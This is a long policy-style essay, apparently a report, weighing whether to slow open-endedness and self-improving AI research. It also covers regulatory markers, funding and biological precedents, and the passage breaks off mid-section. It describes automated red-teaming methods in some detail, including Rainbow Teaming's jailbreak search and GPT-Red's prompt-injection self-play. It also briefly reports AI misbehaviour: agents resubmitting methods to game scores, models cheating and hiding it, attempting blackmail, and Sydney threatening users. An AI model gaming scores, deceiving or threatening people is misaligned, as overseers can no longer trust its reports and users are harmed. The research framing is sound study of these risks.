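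Some AI safety researchers call the effort a developer must spend on staying safe a "safety tax". On one view, this tax would peak with moderately superhuman AI. It would be fairly low for AI at about the human level, which would find it hard to seize power alone, and would eventually fall again once much more capable AI had helped develop a mature science of alignment. Capability research might also race ahead around the peak, because developers can measure capability more easily than safety and so can automate research on it sooner. This is speculative, but it is another reason to expect a late slowdown to be worth more than an early one.

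The clearest successes of open-ended search, such as AlphaEvolve's algorithms, came on problems where a program could score the answers automatically. Good automatic scores for alignment are scarce, so open-ended search would probably speed up capability research first. That is a reason to slow work on open-ended search, and it corresponds to a larger $c$ in the model. A reliable way to score alignment research could reverse this conclusion.

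### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the second premise. It measures how much alignment progress people have made at the danger level, but not how much they need, and open-ended systems may need more. Suppose that ordinary systems at the danger level are safe with 70 units of progress, but open-ended ones need 85. In the case where $b=2$, stopping the research lowers alignment progress from 80 to 75. People would then have 5 units more than ordinary systems require, whereas the 80 units they would have if the research continued are 5 too few for open-ended systems. So if open-ended systems are harder to steer, a slowdown could be right even when it reduces total alignment progress. This argument holds only if the slowdown keeps open-ended systems out of use when AI becomes dangerous, because otherwise people would need 85 units and have only 75.

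Some of the alignment progress made during a delay might not apply to open-ended systems, because methods developed on frozen language models may not work on agents that rewrite themselves.

Delaying advanced AI also prolongs exposure to other extinction risks that it could reduce. Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, tried to estimate the added risk from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, with AI accounting for 5 percentage points. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would remove whatever remained. On these assumptions, each year of delay adds about 0.16 points. At that rate, the two and a half years gained by stopping open-endedness research would add about 0.4 points, and the extra alignment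 work would have to cut the 5-point risk from AI by about 8 per cent to offset this.

Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's figures, and the answer depends heavily on them. For someone who thinks AI is three times as dangerous as everything else combined, the same delay needs to reduce the risk from AI by only about 1 per cent.

In the model, AI is also harmless until it reaches the danger level. If there is some risk every month before then, slower development means more months of exposure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several rules for pacing AI and finds that the same rule can reduce or increase the chance of catastrophe, depending on how safety research works. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the paper's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points relative to full speed.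 Staying under the ceiling slows development so much that a smaller monthly risk can add up to a larger total. Under the same assumption, a rule called "pause with safety" lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20.5 points.

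## What a slowdown would cost in safety knowledge

The break-even rule compares open-endedness research's share of capability growth with its share of alignment progress. The second share is hard to measure, but we can list what safety researchers get from the field and ask whether a pause would destroy it, delay it, or only make them use another method.

| What safety researchers get | Likely effect of a pause |
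|---|---|
| Varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses | Mostly available another way, perhaps with less variety |
| AI agents that do alignment research | Little affected, because current agents work towards fixed targets |
| Experiments on how far people can steer an open-ended search | Postponed, unless the pause exempts small systems |
| Safety methods for AI that keeps making discoveries | Postponed, and too late if people deploy such AI anyway |

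The table covers a pause on only the field's characteristic methods, such as archives and novelty search. A pause on everything that meets Hughes and colleagues' broad definition, including self-play, would sacrifice considerably more safety knowledge.

### Attacks that expose weaknesses

In red teaming, developers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave. People can write only so many attacks, and an algorithm that looks only for successful ones tends to repeat whatever worked last time. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used an open-ended search to keep the attacks varied.

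The archive is a grid of 100 cells, with ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. Each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination of harm and attack style.

1. The system picks a prompt from the archive at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit the new cell. If the result is too similar to the original, the system discards it.
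3. The model under attack answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. Whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer gets the cell.

After 2,000 turns of the search, about 92 per cent of the prompts in the archive worked against two Llama models, and 98 per cent worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These were small open models and the results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are. The search did worse when it ignored earlier prompts or kept each prompt in its own cell, because an attack that works for one kind of harm is often a good starting point for another.

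When the researchers stopped discarding near-copies, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the prompts became much more alike because the search reused its best ones across the grid.

Samvelyan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 to refuse 1,200 of the prompts. The success rate of 300 others fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39 per cent of the new prompts worked. The 300 prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested only whether the new one could resist attacks much like those it had trained on. Anyone relying on them would have thought the problem nearly solved. This is a good argument for open-ended search as a safety tool, since it can be rerun to find new attacks after the model has changed.

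The grid also limits what the search can find. People chose its rows and columns in advance, so the search can't discover a kind of harm outside the ten they listed, and with only 100 cells it will eventually stop producing anything very new.

Some later systems keep the archive. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search that evolves strategies instead of wording, which makes the resulting map of weaknesses easier for defenders to read. *OpenART* (2026) evolves whole environments in which to attack AI agents. Removing its archive lowered the attack success rate by only 3.9 per cent, though an archive is mainly meant to provide variety.

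According to *AutoPI* (2026), many of the strongest recent attackers are trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI built one of them, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes its training as the largest documented safety training run. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, file or other material that an AI agent reads. It is rewarded when a defending model fails, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both learn at the same time, so the attacker has to find new weaknesses as the defender fixes old ones.

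OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had. This is OpenAI's account of its own system, and Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness far from solved. OpenAI has since moved to newer attackers and reports using its latest internal ones to test GPT-6 Astra.

Reinforcement learning can lose some of the variety that an archive protects. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender in three separate runs, rewarding only success. After training, the attacker's first attempts succeeded against the original defender 58 to 81 percentage points more often than before, but its attacks for any given goal kept only 61 to 63 per cent of their original spread. Tava saw interim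 results before deciding when to stop, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up study, finds that updating the defender delays this narrowing of attacks but doesn't prevent it. It also cites another self-play experiment that produced diverse attacks, so the problem may depend on how researchers set up the training. Rewarding variety directly may not solve the problem, because attackers tend to find ways to collect the reward without becoming usefully diverse.

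A pause on archives would therefore leave developers with strong attackers but perhaps less complete knowledge of their models' weaknesses. A pause on self-play would also stop GPT-Red, so OpenAI would lose an important defence against prompt injection while continuing to release agents that need it, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

### Automated alignment research

AI agents can also look for ways to fix a model's faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tests teams of five Claude agents on one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method, and applies it to a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. It then sees how the model scores on three to five benchmarks and posts the result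 to a shared forum. The agents repeat this process for up to 48 hours.

The agents reduced all ten failures in the study. Their best methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 2.4 per cent of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Twenty-eight safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the winning automated method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

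People chose the failures to target and the benchmarks, but the agents could try almost any training method that didn't copy a stronger model. Like the agents in an open-ended archive, they built on one another's code, but their methods varied little. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Variety declined slightly as scores rose, and broader exploration wasn't associated with better results.

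Two extra runs were closer to open-ended search, because a judge model accepted only methods it rated as novel. Results on the target benchmarks were as good as before or better. In a broader audit of behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. There was only one run for each failure, so it is too early to say whether requiring novelty helps.

So a pause on open-endedness research would hardly affect this work as it stands, but it could hinder it more later. These agents need a benchmark to aim at, and Chen and colleagues concede that some new or rare failures don't have one. Open-ended search is well suited to looking for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

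*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be confident that a system was aligned when it wasn't. Open-ended search might help most with the alignment problems where people are least able to check its results.

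### Small experiments on steering

The safety knowledge most specific to open-endedness research is how far a designer can control an open-ended search. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed studying this in systems where failure would do little harm. Later studies offer some evidence on their questions, although the researchers were testing something else.

Ecoffet and colleagues' test of repeatability splits one search into several copies, and Tava's three runs give a rough idea of what it might find. In one run, the variety of attacks rose by 41 per cent after a single update. In another, it rose by 66 per cent after two, and in the third it hardly rose. Yet all three ended within about two percentage points of each other. Such repeatability would help designers who work by trial and error. But the runs had different random seeds from the start, so they don't show what happens after a shared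 history. Similar totals can also come from quite different attacks.

Ecoffet and colleagues also wanted to find changes to a search that reliably steer its results. A researcher could vary the selection pressures and settings, or train a controller that chooses the incentives needed to produce a stated outcome. Chen and colleagues' study suggests that some obvious changes have little effect. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made little difference to their final scores, and giving each of the five agents a different human idea didn't help either. In an exploratory test, the training objectives available to the agents mattered more than the data. The plain English instruction in the OMNI experiment had a stronger effect.

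Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for finding good results without trying catastrophic ones. They suggest testing it with the same kind of grid that Rainbow Teaming uses. The algorithm gets a list of cells to fill and a list of forbidden cells, and must fill the first list without finding a high-scoring entry for any cell on the second. In a simpler version, a search has to discover as many new robot behaviours as it can without evaluating one that makes the robot hit a wall.

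Rainbow Teaming's results suggest why it might be difficult to keep a search out of a forbidden cell. If a small rewrite can turn an attack for one cell into an attack for another, a search that does well near the forbidden cell is probably only a few steps from filling it. A cautious designer might have to rule out the neighbouring cells too, and lose some good results.

Most of these experiments would run in a small sandbox, so a pause that exempted small systems would lose little of this knowledge. Without an exemption, researchers would know no more about steering at the end of the pause than at the start.

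But better steering also makes open-ended systems more capable. Hughes and colleagues point out that a search through all of mathematics could get stuck on obscure theorems, and a search through all proteins could keep producing useless ones. A method that steers the search away from danger might also steer it towards useful discoveries, so this research would add to both sides of the break-even rule.

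### Whether safe AI needs open-endedness research

Hughes and colleagues make the much bigger claim that research on open-ended systems will be essential for safely deploying any AI that is becoming more general and autonomous.

Hughes and colleagues describe people and AI systems building on each other's knowledge, with risks at each point where one learns from or guides the other. Even if developers made every part safe, the whole could fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Two open-ended systems might interact so badly that both stopped producing anything new, and people would then be less able to respond to new problems. The researchers think such failures may be impossible to predict, because new knowledge is unpredictable, but that people may be able to solve them as they arise. They therefore want safety measures that adapt to and grow stronger from each failure.

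This is a good argument for adaptive defences, but it doesn't show that they have to come from open-ended AI. Hughes and colleagues themselves say that human technology is already open-ended, and societies already respond to new dangers with research, laws and institutions. People would need open-ended AI for this only if new dangers arrived too quickly for people to handle, which seems most likely once somebody has built powerful open-ended AI. A delay that covered all such systems would postpone both AI-based defences of this kind and the need for them.

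The argument is stronger against a one-sided delay, because other laboratories would keep making AI more general and autonomous while research on adaptive defences would stop.

*Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, disputes the general claim that alignment researchers need more advanced AI to study. It points out that nobody knows exactly why Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened users. Other models have cheated and tried to hide it, or attempted blackmail in controlled tests. It argues that existing models already offer enough unexplained behaviour to keep researchers busy for decades, so a company that built AI in order to study alignment has what it wanted and can stop.

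That is a convincing reply to anyone who fears that researchers would run out of material, but less so to Hughes and colleagues, who worry about a particular kind of system. Existing self-modifying agents can show how an agent changes over 50 rounds of rewriting itself, which Sydney's threats can't. Researchers still have a great deal to explain about why those agents become less safe.

The reply also makes a temporary delay harder to defend, because if today's models contain decades of work, waiting until interpretability catches up could take decades. This doesn't weaken the case in *If Anyone Builds It*, which rejects the whole current approach to AI. But someone who favours a short pause has to say which questions can stay unanswered when it ends. Chen and colleagues' results somewhat support a less demanding standard, because their agents reduced several failures without first explaining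 the causes.

### What researchers can learn without a frontier model

How much safety knowledge a delay would hold back depends partly on how much of it requires the most advanced models. Finding a particular model's weaknesses usually requires that model. Rainbow Teaming's attacks were, on average, about half as successful against models other than the one they were developed on, but the results varied widely. Attacks developed on Llama 3 worked 66 per cent of the time against GPT-4o, while those developed on Mistral 7B worked 1 per cent of the time against Llama 2.

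Such searches can also take a lot of compute. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, broadly applicable ways around a model's safeguards. That is about 80 years of work for one A100, the chip OpenAI uses as its unit. Tava needed only one A100 per job to study how attackers lose variety. Studying how a search behaves often takes much less compute than studying the weaknesses of a specific frontier model.

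Most experiments on self-modifying agents need access to a frontier model but don't involve training one, and many university groups could afford even the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. A pause only on training new models would let this work continue, but it also wouldn't cover many of the agents that critics worry about.

Small systems can't show whether a new problem appears only at higher capability. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too minor in weak models for anyone to have built a test for them, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. If Clune is right that capability could jump suddenly, good behaviour in a sandbox would be even weaker evidence of how a system will behave after the jump. Exempting small experiments from a slowdown would therefore preserve the easiest lessons but postpone some of the most important ones. That may be a reasonable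 trade-off, because learning the postponed lessons requires building the systems that a critic has most reason to delay.

The exemption would also allow some work that could raise capability. Samvelyan and colleagues used nearly the same method to find trivia questions that Llama 2 7B answers wrongly, checking its answers against those of a larger model. They say Rainbow Teaming could lead to continuous self-improvement with little human involvement. A program that keeps finding questions just beyond a model's ability is similar to the generator of training environments that Clune wants for building general AI.

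We would probably lose little safety knowledge at present from a pause that covered only archives, novelty search and similar methods. Those methods also seem to contribute little to current AI progress, so the break-even rule compares two small and uncertain shares. A broader pause would raise both shares, because self-play and other kinds of reinforcement learning matter much more to capability and also produce some of the best automated red teaming.

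A slowdown would also delay benefits outside safety. Hughes and colleagues expect responsibly developed open-ended AI to speed up science and technology and make people more creative. The benefits so far, such as the algorithms AlphaEvolve found for Google, are real but fairly modest. A slowdown would probably postpone most such discoveries rather than prevent them, and researchers might reach some of them by other methods. The delay would matter most for something like a treatment for a fatal disease.

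## Whether open-endedness research can be separated out and restrained

The fourth premise of the argument for slowing is that somebody can hold back this one line of research without the effort moving elsewhere. To do that, a funder or regulator would first have to decide which projects count as open-endedness research, and would then need some influence over the people working on them.

The standard definition doesn't settle which projects count, because whether a system's products are novel and learnable depends on the observer. *Position* (Sheth et al., 2026) adopts the definition but acknowledges that it is subjective. It describes a continuum from static models, through language models with memory and self-evolving agents, to fully open-ended systems, and uses "open-ended AI" for much of that range. It also acknowledges that few people use fully open-ended systems yet. A rule limited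 to those systems would therefore cover hardly any current product, while a looser rule could cover an assistant that remembers personal details about its user.

In 2019, Clune expected a similar difficulty. He thought researchers would mix AI-generating algorithms with hand-built components, so it would often be hard to say which path to general AI a project was on. This ambiguity would be a problem for a regulator, who would have to defend the classification against legal challenges from companies.

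### Five possible markers

A workable rule would need to rely on features that an inspector could check. Three useful test cases are the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself; AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs to solve problems people have chosen; and Voyager, which plays Minecraft. A critic worried about steerability would presumably most want the rule to cover the Darwin Gödel Machine.

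| Marker | Darwin Gödel Machine | AlphaEvolve | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its own code or weights | Yes (code) | No | Arguable |
| Sets its own tasks | No | No | Yes |
| Keeps a growing archive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has no stopping condition | Depends on whether a budget counts | Depends on whether a budget counts | Depends on whether a budget counts |
| Uses as much compute as frontier training | No | Probably not | No |

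**Changes to its own code or weights.** AlphaEvolve doesn't meet this marker because it edits other programs, not its own search procedure. Voyager is arguable because it adds skills to a library but doesn't change the program that runs it. Every neural network's weights change during training, so the rule would have to focus on changes after release. Even then it would cover some fairly ordinary business software. Inc. Russia describes Noeri, a startup that has raised $110 million and wants its systems to analyse their own errors in use, correct their instructions, reorder their tool calls and retrain some of their models. Noeri says its customers' specialists will approve the changes. An exemption for approved changes would cover Noeri, but it would also cover a laboratory where someone approves changes without reading them.

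**Self-generated tasks.** People chose the problems for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve, so this marker misses the two systems that more plausibly added useful capability. It could also cover an ordinary coding agent that breaks a job into steps and writes its own tests. Clune suggested that a generator of training environments could build tasks from textbook problems, online videos and existing machine-learning benchmarks. An inspector would struggle to tell whether people or the generator had set those tasks.

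**A growing archive** is the only marker that clearly covers all three systems. But a rule based on it would also cover a coding agent on an ordinary software project, because programmers routinely keep every earlier version of their code. It would also miss an agent like DeepMind's AdA, which stores what it has learned in its neural network.

A rule could restrict systems that have no stopping condition. This sounds closest to the idea of open-endedness, but developers could very easily evade it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run ended after 80 iterations because its designers had chosen that number, and another developer could choose a billion. The rule might also miss the kind of project Clune considers especially dangerous, because an AI-generating algorithm could stop when it passed the Turing test. But it would cover an email assistant that runs until its owner switches it off.

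A rule based on training compute would cover ordinary frontier training but miss most published open-ended systems. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000. If all of that had gone on renting A100 chips at an assumed $2 an hour, it would have bought 11,000 GPU hours, which at top speed comes to about a thousandth of the EU threshold. OpenAI used more than 60 times as many GPU hours just to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Strictly, none of the Darwin Gödel Machine's compute would count toward such a threshold, because the system doesn't train its language model.

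### A narrower rule

Combining the markers works better. A rule could cover any system that keeps earlier versions of an agent, returns to weaker versions as well as the best one, and lets the agent modify itself without a person approving each change. This rule would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine but not AlphaEvolve, Voyager or ordinary coding agents.

A developer could avoid this rule by always building on the best agent so far. When Zhang and colleagues tried that, the agent still achieved about two-thirds of the full system's improvement on SWE-bench, so the developer would keep most of the benefit. The rule would be more useful if it dropped the condition about weaker versions and covered all unapproved self-modification, but it would then restrict self-improvement whether or not the search was open-ended.

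A marker for open-endedness research could also be too broad. If it included the coding agent Devin, a dispute about a research field would become one about a large and fast-growing industry. Devin's customers include Nvidia and Citigroup. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at $78 Billion in New Round* reported that the annualised revenue of Cognition, which makes Devin, had passed $1.4 billion, up from $900 million in September.

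### Who does the work

Clune wrote in 2019 that very few scientists were pursuing AI-generating algorithms, compared with tens of thousands on the manual path. The field still has a strong base in universities, including University College London and the University of British Columbia. *Position* cites dedicated workshops in 2023 and 2024 and a keynote by Tim Rocktäschel at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

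Google DeepMind has been the most visible of the large laboratories, having produced the standard definition of open-endedness, AdA and AlphaEvolve. Chinese companies have recently announced related work, which they usually call recursive self-improvement. According to Huxiu's survey of the sector, *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), Alibaba's chief executive has described recursive self-improvement as the route to superintelligence, and ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu have published models, papers or engineering work on it.

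The startup most plainly committed to open-endedness is Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune and Rocktäschel co-founded with Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of Salesforce. In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company predicts that the fastest path to superintelligence will use "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The investment firm GV says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that it co-led the $650 million round, which valued the company at $4.65 billion, and that four of the company's employees wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper with Clune.

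Other companies have raised more, but they are less closely connected to open-endedness. Huxiu informally counts over $3 billion for self-improvement startups in six months, including $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, which the AlphaGo developer David Silver founded. That total covers methods as different as chip design, automated laboratories and further training of existing models, so not all of it is for open-ended search. In December 2026, CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reported that Dean's company had completed more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure.

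It is also unclear how much the money has achieved. Amazon (2026), announcing a cloud-computing deal with Recursive, credits Recursive's automated research system with new records on three benchmarks. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, where the agents METR tested made only small contributions. If outsiders confirm Recursive's result, it would weaken the earlier evidence that AI struggles with heavily optimised problems. But both companies stand to gain from the claim, and Huxiu wrote in October that Recursive had not yet produced verifiable research results.

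### Who could restrain them

Grace lists several ordinary ways to slow AI research, such as persuading funders, changing how journals publish results, and reducing the supply of computing power. None of them reaches everyone who works on open-ended search.

Public research funders influence universities most, though a $22,000 experiment might go ahead without them. Startups depend on private investors, who usually invested because of the research that a critic wants to delay. Some governments have become investors too. Huxiu reports that Britain's sovereign AI fund joined Ineffable's funding round, and that one Shanghai government fund has invested in three Chinese self-improvement startups. These governments are poorly placed to demand a halt, but making further funding conditional on safety audits seems more realistic.

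Conferences could require authors to test whether self-modifying agents become less safe, or refuse some papers. This would affect universities and any company that wants scientific recognition. Grace also suggests that a journal could verify a result and announce that it exists without releasing the details, which would let researchers claim credit while slowing the spread of the method. But authors can post their papers online, and a startup can keep its best work secret and still impress investors.

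A large laboratory can restrict its own staff. 杨's *AI面临失控？* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes voluntary slowing will become normal until the industry has shared safety standards. The article also reports that OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher in less than two years, so voluntary slowing there depends on the company delaying one of its main goals.

Laboratories can also influence outsiders through their terms of service. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Voyager both rely on a language model that somebody else trained. A provider's ban on self-modifying agents would affect university projects too small for any compute rule to cover. But the provider would have to recognise such agents from their requests, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines don't need the provider's permission. Xiaomi has openly released MiMo-V2.6, a model series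 that it calls a key step towards recursive self-improvement.

Compute providers have more influence over well-funded startups. Recursive's deal with Amazon Web Services is worth $410 million over several years, enough to pay for more than 18,000 runs the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Dina (2026) notes in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the deal equals about two-thirds of the money Recursive has raised, and that the company has about 25 employees and calls this the smallest such deal it will sign. Socher told TechCrunch that the company cares less about headcount than "agent count". If agents do most of the research, limiting a company's computing power could restrain it more than limiting its hiring.

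Amazon could probably slow Recursive considerably by refusing to expand the contract or by requiring outside inspections. It has little reason to do either. Amazon plans to develop infrastructure for large-scale automated research with Recursive, whose investors include Nvidia and AMD's venture arm. Nvidia and AMD both sell AI chips. A provider that imposed strict conditions on its own would also risk losing the customer to a rival. Pressure from a cloud provider wouldn't work on Google, which owns its data centres.

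A law could bind universities, startups and large laboratories within one country, and could require all compute providers to impose the same conditions. Recursive is incorporated in London and has offices there and in San Francisco, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), so British and American authorities would both have some power over it. But a law needs a clear boundary more than the other levers do, because a prosecutor has to show that a project broke a rule, while a funder can simply turn down a borderline one.

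The levers seem strong enough to slow a large, expensive project at a startup, particularly if governments cooperated, but they are weak against cheap experiments and against a laboratory that owns its computers. A critic who mainly fears scaled-up open-ended search might accept those limits, but one who fears Clune's sudden jump would still have to worry about the cheap experiments, although Clune expects a successful AI-generating algorithm to need a great deal of computing power.

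### Whether somebody will build it anyway

Trying to restrain open-endedness research may be pointless if people will develop open-ended AI regardless. Clune raised that possibility as one of three reasons for publishing a paper that recommended a path he thought more dangerous. He found it hard to imagine that society would not take the fastest path to general AI, because he struggled to think of any powerful technology that people had not invented soon after they became able to. He also believes that technological progress usually does more good than harm, although he admitted that this technology might be an exception. Finally, he thought society would prepare better if the risks were public instead of known only to a few experts.

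He wrote that very intelligent people disagreed with him about publishing, and that he had discussed the decision with them at length. His conclusion about inevitability was also conditional, describing what would follow "if it is inevitable".

Seven years later, Clune is more definite. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that he believes humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best thing he can do is help make it safe. He expects superintelligence to cure diseases and create abundance, and he points to Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for attacks, as an open-ended method that helps safety. He says he has lost sleep over the risks. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, but he now has a company whose success depends on the research continuing.

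Grace thinks people exaggerate the economic forces behind new technologies. She lists technologies that she guesses are valuable but that people have slowed or not pursued for safety or ethical reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food have also progressed more slowly than they might have.

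Her best example is probably human cloning and genetic modification. These could make a country more competitive, yet almost all countries have refrained from pursuing them without needing an explicit international agreement. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Valuable inventions can also go undeveloped for a long time when nobody is trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the start of that period. If even penicillin could go undeveloped for 11 years, the timing of an invention depends quite heavily on what particular people choose to work on.

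Clune's claim is about whether people invent powerful technologies, but several of Grace's examples, such as nuclear energy, are technologies that people invented promptly and then used less than they could have. People have already invented the first methods for open-ended search. The remaining question is mostly whether they will improve these methods and spend hundreds of millions of dollars running them, and Grace's examples are more relevant to that question.

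These comparisons are still imperfect. A nuclear plant is hard to hide and a cloned child takes decades to grow up, whereas anyone can copy a search algorithm in seconds, and it may produce a profitable result within weeks. Many people also find human cloning repugnant, while a program that improves its own code mostly excites investors. Grace is right that nobody has an economic reason to build an AI they expect to destroy the world, but the people building self-improving AI don't expect that.

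The bigger weakness in Clune's argument is that an "inevitable" technology can still be delayed, and a delay of five years can be worthwhile. His 2019 appeal for more researchers and money suggests that individual choices affect the date. If the field was so neglected that adding researchers would speed it up, then losing researchers would have slowed it down. With several well-funded companies now competing, any one person's decision probably matters less than it did then.

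### How a restriction could leak

A project can change its name more easily than its methods. Clune avoids calling AI-generating algorithms "evolutionary", partly because the outer search could use other techniques and partly because he worries that many machine-learning researchers would dismiss anything with that label. His choice was reasonable and not an attempt to evade a rule, but it shows how little a label reveals about the method. A company facing restrictions on open-endedness could simply stop using the term.

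The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" is no more stable. In NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, Socher says that asking one AI to improve another is merely improvement, and that the term should apply only when a system has the ideas, implements them and checks the results automatically. A company could avoid a rule that used this definition by keeping one human step in the process. A rule that named observable features, such as unapproved changes to an agent's code, would be harder to avoid this way.

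Researchers in this area already change employers easily. Rocktäschel led open-endedness research at DeepMind before he co-founded Recursive. Dean and his co-founders left Google for Discovery Loop, which CNA says has a founding team of 43 people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among its investors. In China, Huxiu reports, Luo Fuli left DeepSeek and later led Xiaomi's work on MiMo-V2.6. None of these people was escaping a restriction, so their moves don't show how many researchers would leave if a single laboratory restricted their work. But the moves do suggest that those who left would often do much the same work elsewhere, which can cancel the benefit of a delay.

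It is harder to stop the research from moving between countries, and China already has its own researchers and money for it. Huxiu reports that one company, founded by a Tsinghua University assistant professor in June 2026, raised nearly 400 million yuan in its first three months, partly from local government funds.

An American or British restriction would therefore not cover a substantial amount of the work, though it could still slow companies that depend on American cloud providers or investors. Grace's cloning example shows that countries can hold back from a technology without a treaty if most of them come to regard it as unacceptable. But governments in Britain and China are currently helping to pay for self-improving AI.

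## Research lines that have been paused, in biology and in AI

Scientists have sometimes held back one kind of experiment while the rest of their field carried on, which is roughly what the fourth premise requires. Nobody seems to have tried this with open-endedness research. The closest precedents are two cases from biology and several pauses at AI companies in 2026. Employees of those companies have also proposed a way to slow automated AI research in general.

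### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. For experiments with other animal DNA, Berg and his colleagues asked only that researchers think carefully first.

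This boundary was fairly clear, because biologists knew whether the DNA they were working with came from an animal virus, and narrow enough that most of molecular biology could continue. The letter had no legal force, but Berg later recalled that researchers had observed it universally.

The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter laboratory isolation for experiments that seemed more hazardous. For riskier work, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules along these lines for the scientists it funded.

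The scientists at Asilomar ended the moratorium because they had containment to replace it with, though they hadn't shown that the experiments were safe. Better evidence came later, partly from experiments of the kind they had deferred. NIH researchers put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened bacteria and exposed mice to them in a maximum-containment laboratory. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from about that time. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret it as an overreaction.

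Compliance got harder once researchers were competing with each other. There was almost no biotechnology industry in 1974, but by 1977 insulin was an obvious commercial prize. That year a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified while trying to clone the insulin gene. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from a report in *Science*.

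### Mirror bacteria

The second biological case is the mirror bacterium, which doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Immune systems recognise many threats by their shape, so they might fail to detect it, and most of the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it.

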